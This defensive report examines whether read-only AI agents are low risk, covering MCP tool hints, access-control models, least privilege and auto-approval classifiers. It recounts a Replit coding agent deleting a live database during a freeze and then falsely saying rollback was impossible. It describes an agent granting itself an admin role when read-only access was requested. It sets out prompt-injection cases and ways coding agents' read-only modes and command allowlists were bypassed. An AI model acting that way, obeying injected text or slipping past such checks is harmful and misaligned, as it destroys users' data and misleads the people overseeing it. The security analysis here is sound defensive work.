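# Are read-only and observation-only AI agents low risk?

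## What is a read-only agent?

A read-only agent is an AI agent whose tools are for retrieving information, not for changing any system. It can search a mailbox, open documents, query a database or fetch web pages, but it has no tool for sending a message, editing a document or deleting a record. Designers of AI products often treat this restriction as a safety measure because they reason that software that cannot alter anything cannot do much damage. Whether they are right depends on the kind of damage and on what "read-only" means, since people use the term for several different arrangements.

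In this report, an AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue text) connected to software that lets it do things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, defines tools as functions that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify its surroundings. The model only produces output. To use a tool, it produces a tool call, a structured piece of output that names the tool and its inputs, and the software recognises and runs the call. The software then adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text and images available to the model when it produces its next output. The context also includes the user's question and the developer's instructions. Prompt injection means placing text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

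Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard. An MCP server is a small program that packages one or more tools, such as a calendar or web browser tool, so that any compatible agent can use them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post on Stein's study, compares the standard to a universal plug.

### An assistant that can only answer

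Suppose Ines, who runs a small shop, has an assistant that can search her mailbox and open messages, list her documents and open them, search the web, and fetch a page from its address. Apart from reading, it can only answer her, because it has no tool that sends, saves, buys or deletes anything.

Ines asks whether the new rent in her landlord's letter is allowed under her lease and normal for the area. The model first outputs a tool call to search her mail for the landlord's name. The software runs the search and adds the letter to the context. Next, the model calls the file tool, and the software adds the lease. The model then searches the web for local rents and requests a letting agent's page. After these steps, it tells Ines that the increase is larger than the lease permits.

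Ines's mailbox and documents are unchanged. But the context now contains a private letter, a contract and a page written by a stranger, and the software has sent a request to the stranger's server. Ines may also be about to write an angry reply to her landlord.

Reading tools like hers are easy to find. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026, and used a language model to sort them by direct impact. Perception tools gather information, for example by querying a database or searching the web. Reasoning tools process it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or clicking a mouse. Of the published tools, 50.6% were for perception, 13.4% for reasoning and 36.0% for action.

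Downloads lean the other way. Action tools went from 27% of downloads at the start of the period to 65% at the end, mainly because developers took up general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. (The UK AI Security Institute's blog post puts the starting share at 24%. The paper has 27% in its abstract, its results and its conclusion.)

The 65% is based on downloads, which count installations rather than how often agents write, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. The method counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server. Most servers bundle reading tools with writing tools, so a developer who installs one only to read files still adds to the action total. Human checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. The trend is probably more reliable than the 65% itself, because the same counting rule applies throughout.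 It suggests that developers increasingly have to make a deliberate choice to give an agent only reading tools.

Stein took the three categories from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. NIST also offered a second scheme, which classifies agents by both their permissions (read only, constrained write, write) and the kind of environment they work in. For read-only access in a trusted environment, NIST gives the example of retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up passages in a document store and adds them to the model's context. For an untrusted environment, the example is "deep research", where an agent gathers material from the open web. Ines's assistant does both when answering a single question.

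### Three arrangements with one name

The strongest form of read-only access is a permission that the resource itself enforces. Ines's mail provider issues the assistant a credential (a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system) that only allows reading. If the model produces a request to delete a message, the provider refuses it. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) builds its permissions this way. Each of its 15 permissions corresponds to a real credential, such as a database access certificate. There is a permission to read the database but none to write to it, because the company policy in the paper's scenario never lets agents write to databases.

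A developer can also leave out the tools that can write or change data. The model cannot usefully call a tool that does not exist, even if an injected instruction tells it to. But this restriction is only in the agent's software, and the agent's credential may allow more. Ines may have granted the assistant full access to her mail when she set it up. Its tools would still be read-only until someone added one for sending replies. GitHub, the code-hosting service, offers a read-only mode of this kind for its MCP tools, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the standard's blog.

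MCP lets a tool's supplier attach short descriptions called annotations, one of which, readOnlyHint, indicates whether the tool modifies its environment. The agent's software may skip asking the user for confirmation if a tool is labeled read-only. But as the blog post points out, a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns against ever basing decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

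Calling an agent read-only could mean that the mail provider will reject write requests, that the developer gave the agent no tool for making them, or that a supplier declared it read-only. Only the provider's refusal would still block writes if the agent's own software had a bug.

### Watching and advising

Ines's assistant requests items one at a time, and a record of its tool calls shows what it read. An observation-only agent is a read-only agent that receives a stream instead, such as images of the user's screen every few seconds. What enters its context depends on what the user is doing, and no one selects it beforehand.

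An agent is advisory if its only intended effect is the answer it gives a person. The term describes where the output goes, so an agent can fit either of the other two terms with or without being advisory. Ines's assistant is both read-only and advisory. A program that reads server logs and passes its verdict to an automatic alarm is read-only but not advisory, because the alarm acts on the verdict without a person reviewing it first.

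It is debatable whether a system that only observes is an agent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and found that all of them included some ability to affect an environment. They conclude that an entity without that ability is not an agent. They nonetheless put "observation only" at the bottom of their scale of efficacy, which runs from E.0 to E.5 and combines how much a system can change with the kind of environment it works in. The environment can be simulated, physical or "mediated", where the system influences the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. They rate observation-only systems E.0 in all three environments, reasoning that such systems have no direct causal influence.

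Ines's assistant is hard to place on this scale because it scores zero if judged by its tools, which only observe, but higher if judged by its answers, which have their effect in a mediated environment. In that environment, a system with constrained impact scores E.2 and one with comprehensive impact scores E.4, the same as a system with intermediate impact in the physical world. Zero is the right score for a system whose output nobody uses, but people rarely install such systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scores heuristics that need refining for particular deployments, and the assistant's zero depends heavily on the word "direct".

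### A claim about integrity

Designers of permission systems tend to rate reading as low risk. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for governing agents' access to tools, describes write operations as the primary risk surface because they create side effects and are harder to contain than reads. *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, gives browsing a web page and retrieving a weather forecast as examples of low-risk goals.

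Software practitioners seem more cautious when the data is their own. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey in which 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 23.4% said the same of deletion. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since "sensitive data" implies something worth protecting while a deletion can be trivial. Several participants were also warier of write permissions than of read permissions. Even so, many respondents do not seem to think reading is harmless.

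*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* offers a way to reconcile the two views. According to the paper, reading mainly creates a risk of exfiltration (moving private data to someone not entitled to it), while writing creates risks of persistence and impersonation. Computer security has long had separate names for what these harms damage. The US government's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, which NIST issued in 2004, uses three. Confidentiality is lost when someone discloses information without authorisation, integrity when someone improperly modifies or destroys it, and availability when something disrupts access to it or its use.

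In these terms, "read-only" is a claim about the integrity of the system being read. Ines's mailbox will hold the same messages afterwards. Read-only access also helps with availability, since the agent cannot delete her lease. But it doesn't limit where the contents of the lease go once they are in the context. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on access control, notes that a program must read a secret to leak it, but can put bad information into a system without having read anything. An agent with read-only access therefore can't corrupt the system it reads, but it does have the read access that a leak requires.

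Two models from the 1970s make the contrast precise. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began the work that became the standard model of confidentiality. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) reversed its rules to protect integrity. Both models assign levels to subjects (programs that act) and objects (such as files). C denotes a confidentiality level, I an integrity level, s a subject, and o an object that s requests access to. Each model has one rule for reading and one for writing.

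| Rule | Access allowed only if | What removing the write tools does |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula, reading | C(s) ≥ C(o) | Nothing. Someone must still decide which secrets the agent may see |
| Bell-LaPadula, writing | C(o) ≥ C(s) | Settles it for the mailbox and files, but not for the agent's other outputs |
| Biba, reading | I(o) ≥ I(s) | Nothing. Unreliable material still enters the context |
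| Biba, writing | I(s) ≥ I(o) | Settles it for the mailbox and files |

Bell and LaPadula's writing rule protects secrets by stopping a program that has read a secret file from copying its contents into a public one. Anything that carries information outwards therefore counts as writing, even if a product labels it differently. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) classified the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. It counted 44 local reads, 24 writes or outward actions, and one external read, the tool that fetches a web page. The address of the requested page can carry data to whoever runs the site, so in Bell and LaPadula's terms the fetch is also a write from a private place to a public one.

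Biba's reading rule is the least intuitive of the four because it restricts reading to protect the reader. Applied strictly, it would bar a trusted assistant from opening a stranger's page. Biba also described a milder policy, the low-water mark, in which a subject may read the page but its integrity level, I(s), then becomes the smaller of I(s) and I(o). Under this policy, once Ines's assistant has opened the letting agent's page, she should trust its answer only as much as she would trust the letting agent. Model Context Protocol's blog post describes a similar idea for current agents. Once a tool has brought in untrusted material, the software treats the session as tainted and tightens approvals from then on.

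Operating systems deal with part of this by granting privileges separately, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes the same for agents. File reading and network access would be separate permissions, and a skill that summarises documents could not send network requests without explicit authorisation. That works well for a summariser, but answering Ines's question about her rent requires using the private letter and the public web together, and a general assistant often gets questions like hers.

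## What harm does removing write access prevent?

Suppose Ines wants more help, so she gives her assistant four more tools, which send email, delete files, pay bills and install software. The assistant could now send the wrong message, delete a file she needs, pay a fraudster or install something harmful before she has checked anything. Removing the four tools stops it from doing any of this directly. That is most of the case for read-only agents, and it is strong because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

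Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, applies this rule to language models in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. It defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whatever caused that output. The usual causes of this weakness are tools with functions the task doesn't need, credentials with permissions it doesn't need, and high-impact actions that nobody has to approve. For example, an agent that recommends products may only need to read the table of products. OWASP advises giving it a database identity that cannot open other tables or insert, update or delete records, and having the database enforce these limits instead of leaving the decision to the model.

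If the agent's account cannot delete database records, the database rejects every deletion attempted from that account, including those nobody anticipated. By contrast, filtering out injected instructions requires engineers to anticipate what attackers will write, and training a model to make fewer mistakes still leaves some.

Removing write access also gives users time to catch an agent's mistakes. When an agent with write access makes a mistake, it can take effect within a second. The same mistake by a read-only agent usually produces a wrong answer on a screen, which the user can ignore.

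### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that should have prevented any changes to live systems. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called the deletion unacceptable.

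The freeze evidently left the agent's permissions as they were, since the deletion went through. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives the general reason why this kind of order fails: a developer can tell a model to respect a boundary, but the model has no reliable means of enforcing it. If the agent's credential had only allowed it to read the production database, the database would have rejected the deletion command. Everything before that command could have happened just the same, including whatever led the model to produce it. (When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an explanation about panicking at empty query results. A model's account of its own failure is poor evidence of the cause.)

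Read-only access would not have prevented the agent's next mistake, which was telling Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. He recovered the data anyway, but if he had believed the agent, he might have given up on records that still existed.

Masad announced better rollback, a planning-only mode and an automatic separation of development databases from production ones. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". The separation is probably the most useful of the three changes to generalise from. An agent with no write access would have been little use to Lemkin, who wanted it to build software, but he needed it to be unable to write to live data. Developers can set write access separately for each resource, and they get most of the benefit by removing it where damage would be hard to undo.

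### How often do agents do something irreversible?

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which customers' software uses its Claude models, and had Claude classify them. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way.

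At that rate, about eight in every thousand tool calls are irreversible, which is a lot for an agent that works all day. But the low share weakens the case for removing write access altogether. A developer could withhold only the irreversible actions, or require approval for them, and let the agent keep its other write tools.

The 0.8% is a rough figure. It covers one provider, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from manually inspecting the underlying data. Sampling individual calls gives extra weight to long workflows, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to undo. Claude could not tell real use from testing. It also saw each call without the whole sequence, so it could miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together do something permanent. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement,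 so the share of calls with human involvement is an upper bound.

Claude also scored the risk of groups of similar calls from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Monitoring the health of computer systems, which is also mostly reading, averaged 1.1. By Claude's estimates, a read can be riskier than a write when the data is sensitive enough. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements, and these examples come from a list of extremes, so they don't establish a pattern.

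### Three ways for Ines's assistant to go wrong

Removing write access can limit the harm from an honest mistake. Ines asks the assistant to sort out the rent, and it mistakes her expired lease for the current one. With write access, it could email the landlord to refuse the rent increase and delete the current lease as an outdated copy. With only reading tools, it gives Ines a wrong answer, and she may notice the date on the lease it cites. If she doesn't, she may send the same email herself, but the current lease will still be in the folder when the landlord replies.

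Suppose someone has hidden text in the letting agent's page telling AI assistants to forward any correspondence about rent to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, an assistant with a sending tool forwards the landlord's letter. OWASP describes a similar attack on an assistant that summarises email. Its developer has chosen a plugin that can also send messages, so a malicious incoming email can make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can only read, a credential that only permits reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. An assistant that can't send messages can't forward the letter. However, the injected text remains in the context and can still distort the answer, and an assistant that fetches web pages has other ways of passing data out.

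The third case is a malicious user, such as an employee who is about to leave and sits down at Ines's computer. With write access, the assistant could pay an invoice from a company the employee owns. A read-only assistant can't, but it can still find the payroll and every supplier's prices, probably faster than the employee could alone. Removing write access therefore protects Ines's money but not her confidential information. To protect that too, she would have to limit what the assistant can read for each person. OWASP recommends that a tool act with the permissions of the individual user. Its example of bad practice is a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but uses an account that can open everyone's.

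### Adding up the expected loss

Ines can compare the two versions of her assistant by estimating, for each kind of harm k, the probability pₖ that it happens within a year and the damage dₖ if it does. Her expected loss is the sum over all kinds:

E[L] = Σₖ pₖ × dₖ

The harms may tend to occur together, but the sum is still correct as long as she counts each loss once. The figures below are invented to illustrate the sum.

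| Kind of harm | With write access | Read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant deletes or alters records | 0.02 × £5,000 = £100 | £0 |
| Assistant pays the wrong person | 0.01 × £8,000 = £80 | £0 |
| Assistant sends a damaging message | 0.05 × £1,000 = £50 | £0 |
| Private data leaks | 0.02 × £10,000 = £200 | 0.01 × £10,000 = £100 |
| Ines follows bad advice | 0.05 × £2,000 = £100 | 0.05 × £2,000 = £100 |
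| Total | £530 | £200 |

Removing write access eliminates the risk from deletions, payments and messages, unless the assistant finds a credential in the user's files that lets it write anyway. It only partly reduces the risk of leaks, because information can still get out by routes other than the sending tool. It doesn't change the risk from the assistant's advice.

Even the zeros in the first three rows are slightly too low, because an assistant that can't make a wrong payment can still recommend one, and Ines may then make it herself. If all the failures in those rows reached her as recommendations and she carried out a share q of them, they would cost her q × £230 a year. With q at 0.1, that is £23. If she carried out every recommendation, removing the write tools would have saved her nothing on those rows.

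### How guidance ranks read access

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* puts read-only agents at the bottom of a four-level scale. Scope 1 agents, which have "no agency", cannot change anything. Scope 2 agents can make changes if a person approves them, Scope 3 agents act without approval once a person has started them, and Scope 4 agents start tasks on their own. In AWS's example, a Scope 1 agent checks two colleagues' calendars and suggests a meeting time, which a person then books. A Scope 4 agent finds in a meeting summary that six people have agreed to meet, and books the slot without anyone asking. AWS describes the move from Scope 1 to Scope 2 as a step up in risk. It worries about agents that can act because a compromised one could carry out unauthorised transactions or modify critical infrastructure, besides leaking information.

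However, AWS's lowest scope, Scope 1, is narrower than "read-only". Its agents also follow predetermined steps and do no planning. Ines's assistant can't change anything, but it decides what to search for and which pages to open, so it doesn't fit Scope 1.

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ties the risk of an agent's actions to factors such as their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. Removing write access narrows the scope and leaves nothing to reverse in the systems the agent reads. But nobody can reverse a disclosure, and IMDA lists both agents' access to sensitive data and their ability to make changes as sources of new risk. What IMDA calls an agent's action-space includes which systems it can reach as well as whether it can read or write.

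In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor. OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and a quarter to 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote and the incidents both supported the rise, which is good evidence for limiting what agents can do. However, the two risks ranked above it, prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, can both affect an agent that only reads. Misinformation ranked seventh overall, but near the top in the incident record alone.

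### When a "safe" label loosens other controls

People choose their other precautions partly by how risky they think a system is. In a shorter overview, the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS says that basic user authentication and read-only accounts "suffice" for identity management in the lower scopes. AWS also warns public-sector customers that treating all AI systems alike can over-constrain low-risk uses. Lighter precautions are reasonable for an agent that looks up free slots in a calendar, but less so for one that reads medical records. The overview does recommend stronger protection for an agent's memory as the data becomes more sensitive, but a busy administrator may well go by the scope number alone.

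The objection is that a "read-only" label leads people to connect more accounts and supervise less. Anthropic has related evidence from Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have replaced some approval with monitoring. Claude Code can write, and the study did not compare it with read-only agents, so the evidence shows that people relax approvals as they gain experience, but not how a safety label affects supervision. Monitoring may also work less well for reading, since opening an unnecessary document causes no visible damage that would prompt a user to interrupt.

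Suppose the label reassures Ines. She connects her payroll and customer records, so a leak would now cost £35,000. She also checks answers less carefully, so her chance of following bad advice doubles to 0.10. The leak term rises to £350 and the advice term to £200. Her total is £550, which is £20 more than when the assistant could send, delete and pay.

More generally, let W be the expected loss that the restriction removed and R the expected loss that remained. Wider access and weaker supervision cancel the benefit if they multiply R by more than 1 + W/R. For Ines, W is £330 and R is £200, so the threshold is 2.65. If the write tools could have done little damage, the threshold is close to 1, and even a modest widening of access outweighs the gain.

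Ines can avoid this by applying least privilege to reading as well. OWASP advises developers not to give a system a tool for fetching web addresses unless it needs one. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for Android app developers, gives browsing the web and sending email as examples of capabilities to withhold unless the app needs them.

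## How do products decide which operations count as read-only?

For each tool call, an agent's software has to decide whether to run it immediately or ask the user first. Running it without asking is called auto-approval, and products mostly reserve it for operations they class as read-only. Mistaking a read for a write makes the user approve something harmless, while mistaking a write for a read lets the agent change something without approval.

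Deciding which operations are read-only is easy for Ines's mailbox, where each tool does one thing. Suppose she also uses a coding agent to look after her shop's website. Coding agents can usually run shell commands, which are typed instructions that operate a computer. One command lists files and another deletes them, but the agent sends both through the same tool, so the software has to work out what each command will do before running it. Products do this in several ways, some of which rely on much weaker evidence than others.

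### Read-only accounts and sandboxes

With a read-only account, the agent's software doesn't have to sort commands, but someone still has to give the account the right permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude instead chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and an automated check caught the mismatch.

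A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic recommends one for Claude Code wherever a restriction has to hold, because rules that match the text of a command can easily miss variations of it. A rule that blocks `git push`, the command for uploading code, doesn't match the same command with an extra option in the middle. A sandbox without network access stops both versions from uploading.

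Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability has to be configured. A crude sandbox also interferes with ordinary work. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents by intercepting their traffic with the model and studying their code. The paper calls the agents A1 to A8 because the researchers were still reporting the flaws to the vendors. A6 used a Linux feature to block all network access, including every legitimate use.

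### Leaving out the writing tools

Even if the account can write, a developer can withhold the tools for writing. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as one against commands that start with `rm` (which deletes files), leaves the tool in place and blocks matching calls. Anthropic stresses that the Claude Code software, not the model, enforces these rules.

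Hiding a tool from the model isn't enough if the software can still run it. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker could get A3 to write a file even in its read-only mode. A3 recognised tool calls by their format in the model's output and didn't check whether the user had disabled the tool, so injected text only had to make the model repeat a correctly formatted call. A8 also ran disabled tools.

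Some developers may have assumed that the model's provider would do this check. The APIs of OpenAI, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok rejected calls to tools that the agent had not offered, but Anthropic's passed them on when Lee and colleagues tested it. A restricted tool list therefore protects the user only if the program that executes the calls rejects calls to any tool not on it.

GitHub's read-only mode for its MCP tools is one such restriction. According to Model Context Protocol, it is the closest thing in production to letting users filter tools by what they do, and no general MCP client offers such a filter. Its low uptake is hard to interpret because many users presumably want the agent to write.

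### Lists of safe commands

Claude Code has a built-in list of shell commands that it treats as read-only. The list includes `ls`, which lists files; `cat`, which prints a file; `grep`, which searches text; `find`, which searches for files; and the read-only forms of `git`, the version-control program. These commands generally run without a prompt in every permission mode. Users can't edit the list, but they can add a rule that requires a prompt for a particular command.

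Such a list can fail because a command's name doesn't determine what it does. Anthropic documents exceptions where Claude Code still asks for permission in Manual mode, and they show several ways a "safe" command can go wrong.

Some commands that normally only read can write when run with certain options. For example, `find` can delete the files it finds or run another program on each of them, so Claude Code asks before running it with those options. It also asks when a `find` command contains an unquoted wildcard, because the shell replaces the wildcard with the names of matching files before the command runs. If one of those names looks like the delete option, `find` will treat it as that option. Someone who can add a file to the folder could therefore change what the command does without editing it.

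Other commands can disclose sensitive information without changing anything. On Windows, opening a file at a network address can send the user's login credentials to the machine at that address. A check that only looks for modifications would allow this. The command `ps` lists running programs, but with one option it also prints their environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Claude Code asks before running `ps` with that option, but until an update in the second half of 2026 it missed one way of writing the option.

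Two commands that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. `cd` moves to another folder, and reading a project's history with `git` normally changes nothing. But a folder can contain hooks, small programs that `git` runs automatically, so running `git` in a stranger's folder can run the stranger's code. Claude Code prompts the user before running the two commands together, even though it allows each one alone without a prompt.

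All of this assumes that the software can tell where one command ends and another begins. A2, one of the agents in *Takedown*, allowed `echo`, a command that only prints text, by default. But shell notation lets a user put one command inside another, and A2 did not recognise one form of this notation, so an attacker could run any command inside an approved `echo`. The vendor has fixed this flaw. Another agent, A4, checked whether the name of an allowed command appeared anywhere in the line, so a destructive command could pass if a comment beside it contained that name.

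A5 and A6 took a blunter approach and asked the user whenever a command contained special characters. As a similar fallback, Claude Code asks whenever it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. This produces more prompts, but developers don't have to anticipate every trick. I expect most of the remaining errors to come from commands that the software parses correctly but whose effects nobody has thought about.

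### What suppliers declare

MCP tools come from thousands of suppliers, so a client (the software that connects the agent to them) can't have a built-in list of read-only operations and has to rely partly on what each supplier declares. Since March 2025, the MCP standard has included four hints for these declarations.

| Hint | What it declares | Assumed if the supplier leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
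| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy things as well as add them | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

A client that follows the defaults will assume that an unlabelled tool may write, destroy data and contact outsiders. Model Context Protocol notes that clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

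A web search tool can correctly be labeled both read-only and open-world. A client that checks only readOnlyHint will run the tool without asking the user, even though the search results may contain text from anyone. The maintainers advise treating whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

The designers disagreed about whether hints were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. They settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. A malicious supplier has an incentive to set readOnlyHint to true, because that value can remove the confirmation prompt. The hint is more useful when a company runs its own server and knows what the tools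 do. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

The maintainers also say that even honest hints don't help a model resist injected instructions and don't enforce anything, which is a job for sandboxes and network controls. A label on one tool also can't describe the risk of a whole session. A tool for searching email is much riskier when the session also includes a web page from a stranger and a way to send data out, a combination that the developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

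### How many tools carry hints, and are the descriptions true?

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, requested a list of tools from each of the 9,234 remote servers in a 27 July 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry. 4,838 servers returned at least one tool. They found that 74.0% of the 98,291 tools had at least one hint.

That figure is misleading, because a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% of the tools carried no hints, and the share with the most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world) fell from 39.9% to 7.3%. A client that followed the cautious defaults would have to ask before calling at least 47.2% of the remaining tools, which gives its developers a strong incentive to relax the defaults.

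Hints were even rarer in a smaller count by Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers on GitHub, which they chose by popularity and then screened by hand. Only 325 of the tools (17.5%) had annotations. The samples are quite different, since the registry census left out servers that run on the user's own machine.

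Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so their census measures what suppliers declare, not whether the declarations are true. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing accuracy by comparing tools' descriptions with their code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and had a language model judge whether each tool's description matched its code. Because the model's verdict depended on the wording of the question, they asked it once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, then had it arbitrate when the answers conflicted.

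The researchers found inconsistencies in 1,907 tools (9.93% of the total), and 35.00% of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool. The true number of inconsistent tools is probably a little higher. When the researchers checked 400 of the model's results by hand, 8 of the 200 tools it had flagged were consistent, and 5 of the 200 it had passed were inconsistent. If those error rates hold for all 17,030 tools with a usable description, about 2,200 are inconsistent.

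Only a minority of these mismatches make a tool that writes data look read-only. The most common kind, at 35.40%, was a description that promised more than the code could do. But 24.8% of the cases, or roughly 470 tools, had undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data, sending data elsewhere or using a lot of computing resources. One tool's description offered to run queries "safely" on a salary database, but its code ran any command it received, including commands that change records, and then saved the changes. Another tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service.

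A read-only database account would have made the first tool's error harmless, and a sandbox without network access would have stopped the second tool's upload. The study compared code with descriptions rather than with readOnlyHint, so it doesn't show how often that hint is false, but its findings show that carelessness can produce a wrong label even when the supplier isn't malicious. Just 8.27% of servers accounted for 60.30% of the inconsistent tools, so checking servers before installing them could avoid many of these errors.

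### A second model that judges each call

In Claude Code's auto mode, another AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now usually start in this mode.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It then approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier, so most reads never reach the classifier. But the first time Claude uses its file tools to read outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user. If the user chooses to keep allowing such reads, it doesn't ask again.

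Web requests go to the classifier, but its default rules allow read-only ones. The rules also block sending sensitive data to outside addresses, so the classifier has to detect when a request that looks like a read sends data out.

When Claude Code sends an action to a classifier for review, it leaves out the results of earlier tool calls. Injected text on a web page therefore can't influence the classifier directly, as it could influence a model that has just read the page. A3 instead let the main model mark whether each call needed approval, and *Takedown* found that injected text could make the model mark a call as not needing it. The drawback of Anthropic's design is that the classifier has to judge an action without seeing the material that may have prompted it. A separate check scans incoming results for suspicious instructions.

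To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Only auto mode blocked the command in 800 cases, and only the tester did in 6.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing to lose, the commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, a news summary of a separate stress test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, many of them because file edits skipped the classifier. This evidence is second-hand, but the two figures are compatible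 if the classifier is good at recognising obvious danger and poor at judging whether the user wanted an action.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode and Auto-review on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no such safeguard, so there were very few successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. The Codex figures better show what a review mode adds, since 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol ran with full access. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

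### Should reads run without asking?

The main argument for auto-approval is that people stop reading prompts when they see too many. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But paid testers in the experiment refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests they became careless.

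Users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 43% of active command-line users have a standing rule that allows a general-purpose interpreter, which can run almost anything. A product that asks before every file read may therefore get less supervision than one that asks only before deletions. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections will be about taste, but users evidently pay attention to questions that are rare and matter to them.

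This is a good reason to let an agent read the files in its own project without asking, but a weaker reason to allow other reads. The experiment swapped in dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure what happens when an agent opens something private. Anthropic also did not test whether people catch dangerous commands more often once the harmless prompts are gone. A product could save the user clicks without allowing an operation everywhere, by allowing reads inside one folder and requests to a short list of websites, and asking about the rest.

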